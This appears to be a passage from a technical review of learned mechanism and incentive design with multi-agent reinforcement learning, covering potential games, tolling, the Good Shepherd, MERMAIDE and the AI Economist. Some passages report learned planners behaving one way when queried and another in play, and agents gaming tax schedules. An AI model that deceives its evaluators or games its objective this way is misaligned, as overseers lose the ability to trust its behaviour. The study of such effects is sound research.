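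Researchers who study auctions by simulation work similarly. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes earlier studies that evaluate a set of rules by approximating the bidders' equilibrium under those rules. One of them compared 14 versions of an online advertising auction to find the reserve score that raised the most revenue. A planner can try all 14 options, but an incentive with several adjustable numbers has far too many versions to try, so the planner has to choose which ones to test with a training run.

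### Potential functions

Mguni and colleagues make this choice easier by restricting the problem to potential games. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every agent's incentives at once. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others don't, its expected return changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

An agent that improves its own return therefore raises Φ, even without access to Φ. Agents that improve one at a time can't cycle back to an earlier joint policy, and the highest point of Φ is a Nash equilibrium. So finding an equilibrium becomes an ordinary maximisation problem, which gradient learners handle well.

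The Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus *c* for cooperating has the potential Φ = (c − 1)(p₁ + p₂). Without a bonus, Φ is highest when neither agent cooperates, although welfare is highest when both do. Selfish learning leads toward the peak of the potential, so the planner needs to move that peak to where welfare is high.

The two-road commute shows why this can make for an easy search. Let *x* be the fraction of commuters on the second road and τ the toll, in hours of a commuter's time. The potential is

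Φ = (1 − τ)x − x²/2,

which peaks at x = 1 − τ. A slightly higher toll moves slightly more commuters off the second road, and the average journey takes 1 − τ + τ² hours. Suppose the planner tries tolls of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 and records averages of 1, 0.79 and 0.91. A parabola through those three points has its minimum at 0.5, the best toll, which the planner has not tried yet.

Bayesian optimisation, the search method that Mguni and colleagues use, is a more general version of this curve fitting. It fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far, which predicts the score of each untested design and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests the design with the largest expected improvement over the best one found. This suits a planner that needs a training run to get each score, provided that similar designs get similar scores.

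Mguni and colleagues' result that the equilibria change continuously with the incentive is too strong as a general claim. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximum value of Φ changes gradually with *c*, but its location jumps from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as *c* passes 1, and this jump can't be predicted from the scores of smaller bonuses. The search works better in congestion problems, where each additional user makes a road or place slightly less attractive. Both of their experiments are congestion problems.

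### Tolls in London and 2,000 moving agents

In the traffic experiment, each agent sends a divisible flow, such as a taxi firm's fleet, from one junction to another. The penalty for using a road is one unit plus a delay that grows with the traffic on it. The planner can add a toll that is a fifth-order polynomial in the road's traffic, and it searches over the coefficients. Mguni and colleagues first tried this on Braess's network, where selfish agents sent all their traffic over the middle link. The planner learned a toll on that link that spread the traffic evenly.

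They then used part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, the planner had selected three roads for tolls. The agents' learning curves run for 6,000 iterations, so if every round was that long, the search took 900,000 learning iterations. Mguni and colleagues call the increase in welfare significant but show it only as a curve, without giving a number. The planner aimed for an even flow across a chosen set of roads, which is a reasonable proxy for short journeys only if those roads have similar capacity.

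The second experiment has 2,000 agents that choose where to position themselves, as freelance taxi drivers do. Their reward is higher in certain places and lower when they are in a crowd or move. The planner's objective is to make their distribution match a target, such as the expected locations of customers. Without the planner's incentive, the agents clustered elsewhere. With the learned incentive, the KL divergence between their distribution and the target fell almost to zero. The planner also handled a version in which the target changed over three time steps.

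A group of 2,000 agents is manageable because each agent responds to the density of agents around it, not to the other 1,999 individually. The planner also designs one incentive function for everybody, so its search doesn't grow with the number of agents. However, it needs the agents' objectives, or a good approximation of them. Minimizing travel time is a plausible guess for commuters, but other populations' objectives may be harder to describe.

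### When one design has several outcomes

A potential can have more than one peak. In the Stag Hunt it is Φ = 2p₁p₂ − p₁ − p₂, which is equally high at mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If the agents start with random probabilities of cooperating and follow their gradients, half the runs end in each equilibrium. A planner that scores "no bonus" with a single run will therefore record a welfare of 6 if the agents end up cooperating or 2 if they end up defecting, depending on where they happened to start.

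Repeating the run from different starting points solves part of this problem but takes more computation. With a bonus of 0.5, seven out of eight random starts lead to cooperation, so the average welfare before payments rises from 4 to 5.5. This average gives the planner a useful signal even though both equilibria still exist. But a real population has only one starting point, and if that is a long-standing habit of defecting, the average over random starts is the wrong forecast.

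Mguni and colleagues also propose incentives that add up to the same total over an episode, whatever the agents do. These incentives leave the set of equilibria unchanged and can only affect which one the agents reach. They did not test this variant in their experiments.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) handles multiple equilibria by defining the agents' response to a design as whatever a specified algorithm returns, which may be one equilibrium or a probability distribution over several. This makes the planner's problem well defined, but the best design is then best only for that algorithm.

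### Scoring the planner while the agents learn

Mguni and colleagues score a design after the agents have settled. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) score it over the agents' entire learning process, arguing that real institutions have to work while people are still adjusting to them. Their co-author Andrea Tacchetti had also worked on OBOE, which left out learning.

Their method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the planner's policy φ stays fixed while agents with random initial policies θ₀ take a number of gradient steps on their own return V:

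θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ∇V(φ, θₜ).

The planner collects a return W(φ, θₜ) at every step. In the outer loop, it adjusts φ to increase the total,

J(φ) = Σₜ W(φ, θₜ),

and the inner loop begins again with new random agents.

Balaguer and colleagues estimate the slope of J in two ways. The differentiable version computes it exactly, by tracing how a small change in φ would alter every later θₜ. This requires equations for both the game and the agents' learning. The other version uses evolution strategies, which need only the final scores. It makes N copies of the planner, adds random noise εₖ to the parameters of each, runs a full inner loop for every copy, and moves φ towards the copies that did well:

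∇J ≈ (1/N) Σₖ εₖ J(φ + εₖ).

They used 256 copies, so each update of the planner required 256 learning runs.

The first tests were 12 repeated two-by-two games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In these games the planner is one of the two players and maximises its own return, so it is closer to an opponent shaper than to a central planner. Its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent took 50 learning steps per inner loop, and the planner made 10,000 updates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions did significantly better than all of several fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and the differentiable version also beat LOLA. In the other 11 games, both versions did as well as the best fixed strategy.

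### A shared pot with simulated and human players

The other test has a true central planner. Four participants each receive an endowment and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the planner decides how to divide it among the participants. The planner must pay out the whole pot, and its objective is to maximise the participants' average income.

Each coin contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total income. If the planner divides the pot equally, a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each coin, so selfish participants learn to keep their money. If it divides the pot in proportion to contributions, a contributor gets back 1.6 for each coin, and everybody should eventually contribute everything. No planner can improve on that final outcome, but it takes time to reach. At each step, a simulated participant changes the share of its endowment that it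 contributes by 0.1 times the slope of its income with respect to that share. Over ten steps of proportional division, a participant with an endowment of 1 raises its share by about 0.6, and one with an endowment of 0.3 by only 0.18.

Balaguer and colleagues trained a small neural network to divide the pot, using the differentiable version with ten participant steps per inner loop and 5,000 planner updates. In simulation, the network produced higher incomes than equal division, random division, and division in proportion to either the amount contributed or the fraction of the endowment contributed. Since division by amount contributed already makes full contribution the best choice, the network's advantage over it presumably comes from getting participants to contribute sooner.

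The team then tested the trained network on people, in 236 groups of four recruited online. The endowments were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and participants' bonuses rose with their income in the game. After a tutorial and one game with equal division, each group played ten rounds under each of two planners, taken from the trained planner and the alternatives. The trained planner again produced the highest incomes.

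This is encouraging, since the network had previously interacted only with simulated gradient learners. But many people dropped out, and the software replaced their choices with random ones. Balaguer and colleagues later excluded these random choices, 39% of all responses, from the analysis. However, the payouts of the people who stayed had still depended on what the random players contributed, so those people were partly learning to respond to noise.

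The planner's preferred design also depends on how long it expects the agents to learn. Suppose the agents take 2 steps to learn their response to design A, which then gives the planner a reward of 5 per step. Design B gives 8 per step, but only after 30 steps of learning, and neither design gives any reward before then. Over 50 steps, A gives a total of 240 and B gives 160, but B overtakes A after about 77 steps. Gerstgrasser and Parkes built a small coordination game with this structure, in which a planner rewarded during the agents' learning did not reliably find the choice that was better in the long run. They acknowledge that early rewards are a legitimate goal, particularly with human participants. The designer has to decide how much the transition matters, because a planner trained on only ten learning steps has little incentive to choose a design whose rewards come later.

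### Reducing the cost of the inner loop

In the matrix games, the evolution-strategies version needed 1.28 billion rounds of play to find five probabilities. It used 10,000 planner updates, with 256 learning runs per update, 50 learning steps per run and 10 rounds per step.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes reduced this to about 50,000 rounds, including the agent's training, by having the agent learn only once. They first trained it against many random planner policies, identifying each policy by the planner's answers to a fixed list of questions, such as "What do you do if the other player defected?" The agent learned to respond well to any set of answers. The planner then trained against this agent, which could respond to each new policy without relearning. The planner's final scores on the 12 games were nearly the same as the Good Shepherd's.

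The same approach worked in a two-player version of *Space Invaders* where one player can sell bullets to the other. But it depends on a short list of questions capturing everything relevant about the planner's policy. Questions about five situations are enough for a player that remembers one round, while a complicated tax schedule would need either a much longer list or an agent that can work out the policy from experience.

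Two other shortcuts can fail. One is to let the agents continue from the policies they learned under the previous design, since a small change should need little relearning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tried this in the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. The planner and the agent got stuck at the agent's favourite place, although the planner could have secured its own favourite by committing to it.

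The second shortcut is to give an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner an agent that instantly plays its best response. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat planner gets full cooperation because it threatens to punish defection. If the agent always cooperates, the planner never carries out the threat and gets no evidence that the threat is valuable. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that in a slightly modified game, two standard learning algorithms move away from tit-for-tat for this reason. They solve this by including the agent's questions about what the planner would do in the planner's training episodes, so that answering "I would defect" earns credit for the cooperation that follows. Evolution strategies don't have this problem because they score whole policies rather than individual actions.

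The planner also has to behave the same way when it answers the questions as when it plays. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it a signal that distinguished the two, it learned to answer like a tit-for-tat player and then defect throughout the real game. Its score rose only because the agent was responding to a policy the planner did not follow.

Other work replaces the inner loop with estimates. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) uses learned value functions to estimate what an agent could gain by misreporting its preferences or ignoring the planner's recommendations, which avoids solving a new reinforcement-learning problem after each change to the rules. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) develops provably convergent methods that need only first derivatives for auctions in which the best bidding strategy depends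 on the rules.

### Meeting an unfamiliar learner

However little compute the inner loop needs, its results apply to the simulated learners inside it. In *MERMAIDE*, Banerjee, Phade and colleagues (2023) train a planner to handle learners not seen in training. They point out that "we cannot reset the real world", so the planner can't run thousands of trials on the people it is meant to influence.

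The agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with fixed average rewards that it must learn, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. The planner's goal is to get the agent to choose one particular action, usually not the one it would come to prefer on its own. At each of 200 steps, the planner can raise the reward for that action by 0.5 or 1 and lower all the others by the same amount, or do nothing. The planner observes the agent's choices but not its rewards or its learning rule. The planner's score is the number of times the agent takes the desired action, minus a penalty for the interventions.

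MERMAIDE has two components:

- a recurrent network, the world model, that predicts the agent's next action from its past actions and the planner's past interventions,
- a second recurrent network that chooses the intervention, using this prediction.

Banerjee and colleagues train the second network by meta-learning. They look for parameters that work well after a small update based on a single episode with a new agent, whereas ordinary training optimizes average performance across the training agents.

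They used 15 agents for training and 10 others, with different rewards, for testing. Some agents were ε-greedy: they took a random action with probability ε and otherwise chose the action that had given the best rewards so far. The others used the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus, scaled by a coefficient β, to actions the agent has rarely tried. UCB agents do most of their exploring early. The table gives average scores over three training runs. The last column is for a simple rule that is given the agent's next action in advance, which no real planner could have.

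| Training agents | Test agents | No intervention | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MERMAIDE, no practice | MERMAIDE, one practice episode | Rule with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, β = 0.17 | UCB, β = 0.17 | 3 | 119 | 148 | 154 | 173 |
| UCB, β = 0.17 | UCB, β = 0.67 | 12 | 77 | 89 | 87 | 126 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 115 | 133 | 138 | 156 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 11 | 22 | 37 | 37 | 62 |

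MERMAIDE did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, even without practice. But its scores fell sharply when the test agents explored much more than the training agents. Part of that fall is unavoidable because, as the last column shows, any planner has difficulty influencing an agent that acts at random half the time.

Changing the agent's learning rule was a harder test. Banerjee and colleagues trained the planner on UCB agents and tested it, without practice, on ε-greedy ones. It scored 103 at ε = 0.1, but only 30 at ε = 0.3 and 8 at ε = 0.4, where doing nothing scored 9. A planner with the same kind of world model but no meta-learning scored 68 at ε = 0.3 and 28 at ε = 0.4. Meta-learning had apparently tuned the planner to the way UCB agents behave, which made it worse with agents that behaved very differently.

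Timing also matters with learning agents. Banerjee and colleagues compared two fixed schedules with the same total cost, one that intervened every ten steps and one that intervened throughout the first 20 steps. Early intervention worked better on UCB agents because they were still exploring. But when the agent's favourite action had a reward 0.91 higher than the planner's choice, the agent discovered this soon after the interventions stopped and abandoned the planner's choice.

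The practice episode conflicts somewhat with the point about resets. After practising on an agent for 200 steps, the planner is run again on the same agent with its memory wiped, so the method needs a spare copy of the agent. The version without practice avoids this and usually scores only somewhat lower. Banerjee and colleagues tested only one agent at a time, in a setting where its actions have no lasting effect on the world. They left groups of agents to future work.

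### Steering without a restart

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, give the planner a single run with the real agents, so it has to find out how they learn while already rewarding them. Before that run, it can practise without limit on simulators of possible learning rules, one of which must be correct.

One experiment uses a Stag Hunt in which the agents learn either slowly or quickly, with some random variation. The planner has 500 steps to bring them to the better equilibrium, and it succeeds if their total payoff ends within 0.01 of the best possible. Huang and colleagues trained one planner strategy for slow learners, one for fast learners, and a third that updates an estimate of which kind it faces.

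| Strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The two learning rates had means of 0.7 and 1.0, so a fairly small error about the agents reduced the success rate from 99% to 13%. Always assuming slow learners is safe here, but it costs 46% more than necessary when the learners are fast. The third strategy avoids most of the failures and most of the extra cost.

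Tracking beliefs becomes impractical when there are many possibilities. In another experiment, ten agents each belong to one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Some types are "avaricious" and learn more slowly when the planner pays them a lot, which prolongs the payments. They behave like ordinary agents until the payment passes a threshold, so a cautious planner can't identify them. Huang and colleagues therefore split the run into two phases. The planner first chooses payments that reveal the agents' types, then steers the agents as if its best guess were correct. The planner identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

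Two studies also combine probing with steering, but their planners must learn what the agents want. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between incentives chosen to reveal the agents' preferences and incentives based on the current estimate of those preferences. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) estimates the agents' private costs from repeated interaction. Its planner's average loss shrinks towards that of a planner that knew the costs from the start.

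A planner needs some prior knowledge of the agents when their types are unknown and they may arrive in the worst possible order. Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*. They prove that if the planner doesn't know how agents respond, its average loss compared with the best fixed incentive may not shrink, however long it continues. The loss does shrink if the planner knows what each type would choose under every incentive, or if responses change smoothly with the incentive.

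An agent that thinks ahead can also mislead a planner that is trying to learn about it, for example by turning down a fair payment now to get a larger one later. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies an agent that has private information and cares about future rounds. The planner has to choose rules under which the agent does best by reporting as if only the current round mattered. This limits the rules the planner can try, which makes it harder to learn how the agent would respond to other rules.

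## Training the planner and the agents at the same time

The AI Economist, a method by Zheng and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train its planner and agents together in one long run. The agents adapt to the taxes while the planner adjusts the taxes to the economy the agents produce. Unlike most of the planners in the previous section, the AI Economist neither restarts its agents for each new design nor begins with knowledge of how they might learn.

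The planner and the agents all learn with PPO, a standard algorithm also used in the climate study. The agents share one network, which takes each agent's skill and surroundings as input, so it can produce different behaviour for each agent. The planner's network sets each of seven marginal tax rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. That allows about 1.8 billion schedules, far too many to test each one in a separate training run.

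### What the agents and the planner maximise

An agent's utility at any moment is

uᵢ = (Cᵢ^(1−κ) − 1) / (1 − κ) − Lᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the coins it holds after tax, Lᵢ is its total labour so far, and κ, a positive number, sets how quickly additional coins lose their value. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this utility. If κ is 0.5, for example, 100 coins are worth 18 and 400 coins are worth 38. Moving 100 coins from the richer agent to the poorer one costs the first about 5.4 and gives the second about 8.3. Redistribution therefore raises total utility, provided the tax doesn't discourage too much work.

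Zheng and colleagues train planners for two objectives. The utilitarian objective is an average of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the agents' total income. Suppose two agents earn 100 and 300 coins. Their total income is 400 and their equality score is 0.5, so the product is 200. If a tax changes their incomes to 120 and 240, total income falls to 360, but equality rises to two thirds and the product to 240. This second objective doesn't count the labour agents put into earning their coins.

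### Keeping the training stable

Training the planner and the agents together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. An untrained agent wanders, expends labour on every move and rarely builds a house. If taxes then take most of what it earns, it may learn that doing nothing is best. The planner's reward also suffers, because it reflects the mistakes of badly trained agents as well as the quality of the taxes.

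Zheng and colleagues deal with this by introducing the difficulties gradually, a technique called curriculum learning:

1. The agents train without taxes for 50 million steps, while the cost of labour rises from a low level to its full value.
2. Taxes begin, with a cap on the highest rate. The cap rises slowly, so that early experiments by the planner can't wipe out the agents' income.
3. The planner's rates are close to random at first. After roughly 30 million steps, the planner starts to optimise them.
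4. The planner and agents continue learning together, for a total of one billion steps with taxes.

Zheng and colleagues add a multiple of the planner's entropy to its objective to keep the early tax rates random. Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the available actions, and it is highest when every action is equally likely. As they shrink the multiple, the planner can increasingly favour the rates that raise welfare. A similar bonus encourages the agents to keep exploring.

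The agents can see the current tax rates, so they learn to respond to many schedules during the random stage. Zheng and colleagues consider this necessary for stable planner training. In the two-level problem, the agents should be close to their best response before the planner relies on their behaviour. Gerstgrasser and Parkes later prepared their agent similarly.

The planner failed to improve welfare when its entropy bonus shrank too quickly, so the timing of the stages matters. Even with the full curriculum, welfare fluctuated early in training before settling at a higher level than under the alternative taxes.

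### A check against the Saez formula

The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at income *z*:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z)).

G(z) is the weight that the welfare objective gives to people who earn more than *z*. a(z) describes the income distribution, and is large if many people earn about *z* compared with the number who earn more. The elasticity, e(z), is the percentage by which people's income rises if they keep 1% more of each additional coin. Taxes should be low when the elasticity is high, because high taxes would shrink the income being taxed.

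Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 agents chooses an amount of labour *l*, earns *l* times its skill ν, and pays a cost of c·l^δ for working. With δ above 1, an agent works until the take-home pay from a little more labour equals the additional cost:

ν(1 − τ) = cδ·l^(δ−1).

If we ignore the hundredth of its own tax that an agent gets back, its income is proportional to (1 − τ)^(1/(δ−1)), so the elasticity is 1/(δ − 1). No agent's choice depends on what the others do. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Both schedules did substantially better than no taxes or a stylised version of the US federal income tax.

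### Gains in Gather-Trade-Build

The Saez formula no longer gives the best taxes in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade with one another and plan over ten tax years. With four agents, the AI Economist raised utilitarian welfare by 8% and equality times productivity by 12%, compared with the Saez tax. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. These figures come from ten training runs in each setting. The AI Economist also achieved the highest average welfare on four other maps, where water separates some agents from the wood. All the comparisons were statistically significant except the one with the US tax on one of those maps.

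Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, so the gains don't depend on chance in a single run. In the four-agent economy, the planner set the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and much lower rates just below and above that range. Compared with the other taxes, the least skilled agents earned 9% more from trading, and the most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the rest. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for them to explain the learned schedules intuitively.

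The Saez formula falls short partly because specialisation makes the agents' incomes depend on one another. Raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled builder, who responds by buying fewer materials. Prices and trade then fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are well below the bracket. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each agent's response as independent.

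Zheng and colleagues trained agents under various flat taxes and fitted a line to the logarithm of total income against the logarithm of the share that agents keep. The slope, about 0.87, is the standard estimate of the elasticity. They then put a range of elasticities into the formula, trained agents under each resulting tax, and found that a value of about 3 produced the highest welfare. Using the standard estimate would therefore have set taxes too high for this economy. With G = 0.2 and a = 2, for instance, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

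The reported gains of 8% and 12% are relative to the Saez tax with the better value, so a bad estimate did not put the formula at a disadvantage. But the formula still had only one adjustable number, whereas the planner could set seven rates separately.

### Tax gaming

Agents also learned to pay less tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose there is no tax on the first 40 coins a year, a 50% tax on the next 120 and a 10% tax on anything above 160. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 coins a year, or 120 in total. If it instead earns 40 coins in the first year and 280 in the second, it pays nothing in the first year and 72 in the second, saving 48 coins on the same total income.

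The saving from tax gaming is possible because the AI Economist's marginal rate drops sharply above 160 coins. Under a progressive tax, where the marginal rate only rises, an agent pays least by earning the same amount every year. Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming under the US schedule, which is progressive.

The planner's tax raised more revenue than the other taxes, even after losses from gaming. The agents learned to game the tax during training, so the planner could account for this behaviour. A planner that assumed the agents' policies were fixed would have overestimated the revenue from the same schedule.

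### Does this escape the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt along with the policy. This is true of the agents' decision rules, since agents can respond to a tax change by learning new behaviour, such as tax gaming, that never appeared under the old taxes.

However, researchers still have to choose the agents' utility function, skills and available actions, which stay fixed. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the labour costs, the skills and κ until incomes under the US-style tax roughly matched the 2018 US income distribution. Matching incomes under one tax does not determine how people would respond to another. In the one-step economy, for any δ above 1, a suitable set of skills can reproduce the same incomes at a tax rate of 20%. Raising the rate to 40% then lowers incomes by 13% if δ is 3 and by 44%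 if δ is 1.5. The agents adapt fully in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about how burdensome work is.

Agents can't respond in ways that the simulator doesn't include. They can shift income between years, but they can't hide it from the planner or move to another country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the AI Economist's ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare objective and on agents not responding in ways outside the modelled actions.

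An alternative is to train simulated households to imitate economic data from real ones instead of maximising an assumed utility, as *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) does. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but changes in working hours, which are central to the effect of an income tax, were harder to predict. Imitation also brings back Lucas's original worry about relying on behaviour recorded under past policies.

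Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for real economies. They acknowledge that their economy has few agents, simple utilities and no grounding in real-world data, and that full rationality is a poor assumption in some settings. They also note that the learned taxes are harder to explain than simpler ones. One risk they list is that somebody could manipulate a future large-scale version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system.

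### The credit-assignment objection

Yang and colleagues object to training a planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the planner adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow in the same episode. Agents update their policies after an episode ends, and an incentive may need many updates to change their behaviour. The planner's reward in an episode therefore does not reflect what the agents learned from that episode's incentives. This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which past action deserves the credit for a reward, because the relevant reward arrives in a later episode.

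The Prisoner's Dilemma makes the problem concrete. Suppose the planner chooses a bonus *c* at the start of an episode, and the agents cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂. After payments, the planner's expected reward for the episode is

2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂ − c(p₁ + p₂).

The agents' policies don't change during the episode, so the slope of this reward in *c* is −(p₁ + p₂). The planner therefore learns to pay less, even if a larger bonus would have led the agents to cooperate later, because each of its updates treats the learning agents' policies as fixed.

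Yang and colleagues argue that a planner that does not differentiate through the agents' learning can succeed only by luck. For it to succeed, an incentive has to change the agents' behaviour, and the planner has to choose the same incentive again in the later episode when the benefit appears. In their Escape Room experiments, such a planner usually failed, while one that differentiated through the agents' learning succeeded.

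The AI Economist avoids part of this problem because its agents see the current tax rates and have practised responding to random ones. If the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma had similar training, they would cooperate whenever they saw a bonus above 1 and defect whenever they saw one below 1. The planner's reward after payments would be 2 for any bonus below 1 and 6 − 2c for any bonus above it. An ordinary reinforcement learner that tried enough bonuses could then find the best one, just above 1, because each bonus's effect would appear in the same episode. So besides stabilising training, the random stage of the curriculum can turn some of the agents' slow learning into a quick response that the planner can observe, though it won't reveal behaviour that agents develop only after long experience with one schedule.

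Yang and colleagues give another reason why the tax game is easier. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn income under almost any tax, so the planner always gets some feedback on their behaviour, even if it comes an episode late. In Escape Room, if an incentive is too small to offset the penalty for pulling the lever, the door stays closed and the planner gets no sign that a larger incentive would work.

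### Replications

Yang and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Economist, using a smaller map, episodes of 100 steps and four training runs. With the curriculum, welfare was high at times during training but ended no higher than under the US tax. The planner set rates above 50% on the three lowest brackets, and the least skilled agent stopped gathering materials. Yang and colleagues suggest that suddenly introducing a planner may have destabilised the agents, and that the curriculum's settings are hard to tune. Their economy differed too much from the original for these results to refute the earlier ones, but they suggest that the method is fragile.

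Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a different weakness in the AI Economist. In *Large Legislative Models*, they replaced everything its planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with constant values, and the planner's performance over three runs did not change. The planner apparently did not need to respond to prices or inventories, and a fixed set of tax rates would have been enough, at least in this economy.

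Gasztowtt and colleagues then compared it with simpler search methods in versions of Harvest, Cleanup and Escape Room. After each choice by the planner, the agents trained for a fixed number of episodes before the planner received its score, so the planner and agents did not learn simultaneously. In Harvest and Cleanup, the agents also started from the same pretrained policies each time. Two of the simpler methods were ε-greedy and UCB, the rules that MERMAIDE's agents followed. Here they chose from a fixed list of taxes or incentives. The table gives the average payoff over ten runs and the number of scoring steps needed to reach it, excluding the steps the agents spent retraining.

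| Planner | Harvest payoff | Steps | Cleanup payoff | Steps | Escape Room payoff | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 44.7 | 984,000 | 43.9 | 2,465,000 | 23.5 | 5,050 |
| ε-greedy | 44.0 | 587,000 | 38.2 | 2,003,000 | 24.0 | 4,840 |
| UCB | 47.5 | 1,574,000 | 25.9 | Did not converge | 26.4 | 4,301 |

The best possible payoff in this version of Escape Room is 28, so the reinforcement-learning planner came fairly close once the agents had time to respond. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that the difficulty lies in the delay between an incentive and its effect. But ε-greedy did about as well in Harvest and Escape Room, in fewer steps. The AI Economist did clearly better only in Cleanup, where agents don't behave sensibly unless the incentive for actions other than harvesting and cleaning is close to zero. It could learn this quickly because it chooses each incentive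 separately, whereas the simpler methods had to try whole combinations of incentives.

### Larger economies and competing governments

Later work has kept the learning government but changed the economy. In TaxAI, a simulator with many households, the government sees only summary statistics and sets taxes on income, wealth and consumption, while households learn how much to work and save. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income to TaxAI, and the government learns to set it together with the taxes.

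*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies several governments that compete for capital. Each government has its own households, and capital flows away from places where the capital tax is above average. A government must therefore learn while its households and its rivals are changing their behaviour.

Guo and colleagues stabilise training by keeping each government's policy fixed for several steps at a time, so that households have a stable policy to respond to. They also introduce competition gradually, with capital almost unable to move at first and fully mobile after 1,000 episodes. Training alternates between two stages. Governments and households first learn without competition, and then the governments adjust to one another while the policies learned within each group stay fixed.

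With two governments, average output was 4.1% higher under the new method than under IPPO, a version of PPO in which every agent learns independently. Income and wealth inequality were about 5% lower, but household consumption was also 4.8% lower. Two other standard algorithms came within 1% of the new method's output, so its main advantage over them was much lower inequality. With five governments, it produced the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods, but also the lowest output.

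## Differentiating through the agents' learning

The delay between an incentive and its effect matters less to a planner that can calculate how the agents will learn. The planner works out how a small change in the incentive would alter the agents' next update, and how that update would alter welfare. Baumann and colleagues took this approach in their 2018 method, adaptive mechanism design. In it, a planner outside the game uses LOLA's one-step forecast of another agent's learning to set rewards and punishments that are meant to raise the group's welfare.

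Baumann explains the motivation in a blog post, *Mechanism design for AI*. Conflicts between future AI agents could escalate badly, and one remedy would be "policing AIs" that stop other agents from doing harm. The 2018 paper tests a simplified version of this idea in two-by-two games.

### Looking one update ahead

Let θ be the parameters of all the agents' policies, θᵢ those of agent *i*, and φ the planner's parameters. Agent *i*'s expected return is Vᵢ(θ) from the game plus Bᵢ(θ, φ) from incentives. Welfare before incentives, W(θ), is the sum of the Vᵢ.

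The planner wants to increase welfare W, which depends on the agents' current policies and not directly on φ. A new incentive changes those policies only after the agents learn from it. The gradient of W with respect to φ is therefore zero, so plain gradient ascent does not change φ.

Baumann and colleagues assume that each agent takes a gradient step of size η on its total reward:

Δθᵢ = η ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ).

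The planner maximises welfare after that step. For small steps, this is approximately

W(θ + Δθ) ≈ W(θ) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢW(θ).

Now φ matters, because Δθᵢ contains Bᵢ. Neither W(θ) nor Vᵢ depends on φ, so differentiating leaves

∇_φ W(θ + Δθ) ≈ η Σᵢ (∇_φ∇ᵢBᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢW(θ).

The first factor measures how the planner's parameters change the direction in which agent *i* learns. The second measures how much a change in agent *i*'s policy benefits the group.

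In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus *c* for cooperating, each agent has one parameter, and its probability of cooperating is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. If both agents cooperate with probability p, each agent's own slope is

p(1 − p)(c − 1),

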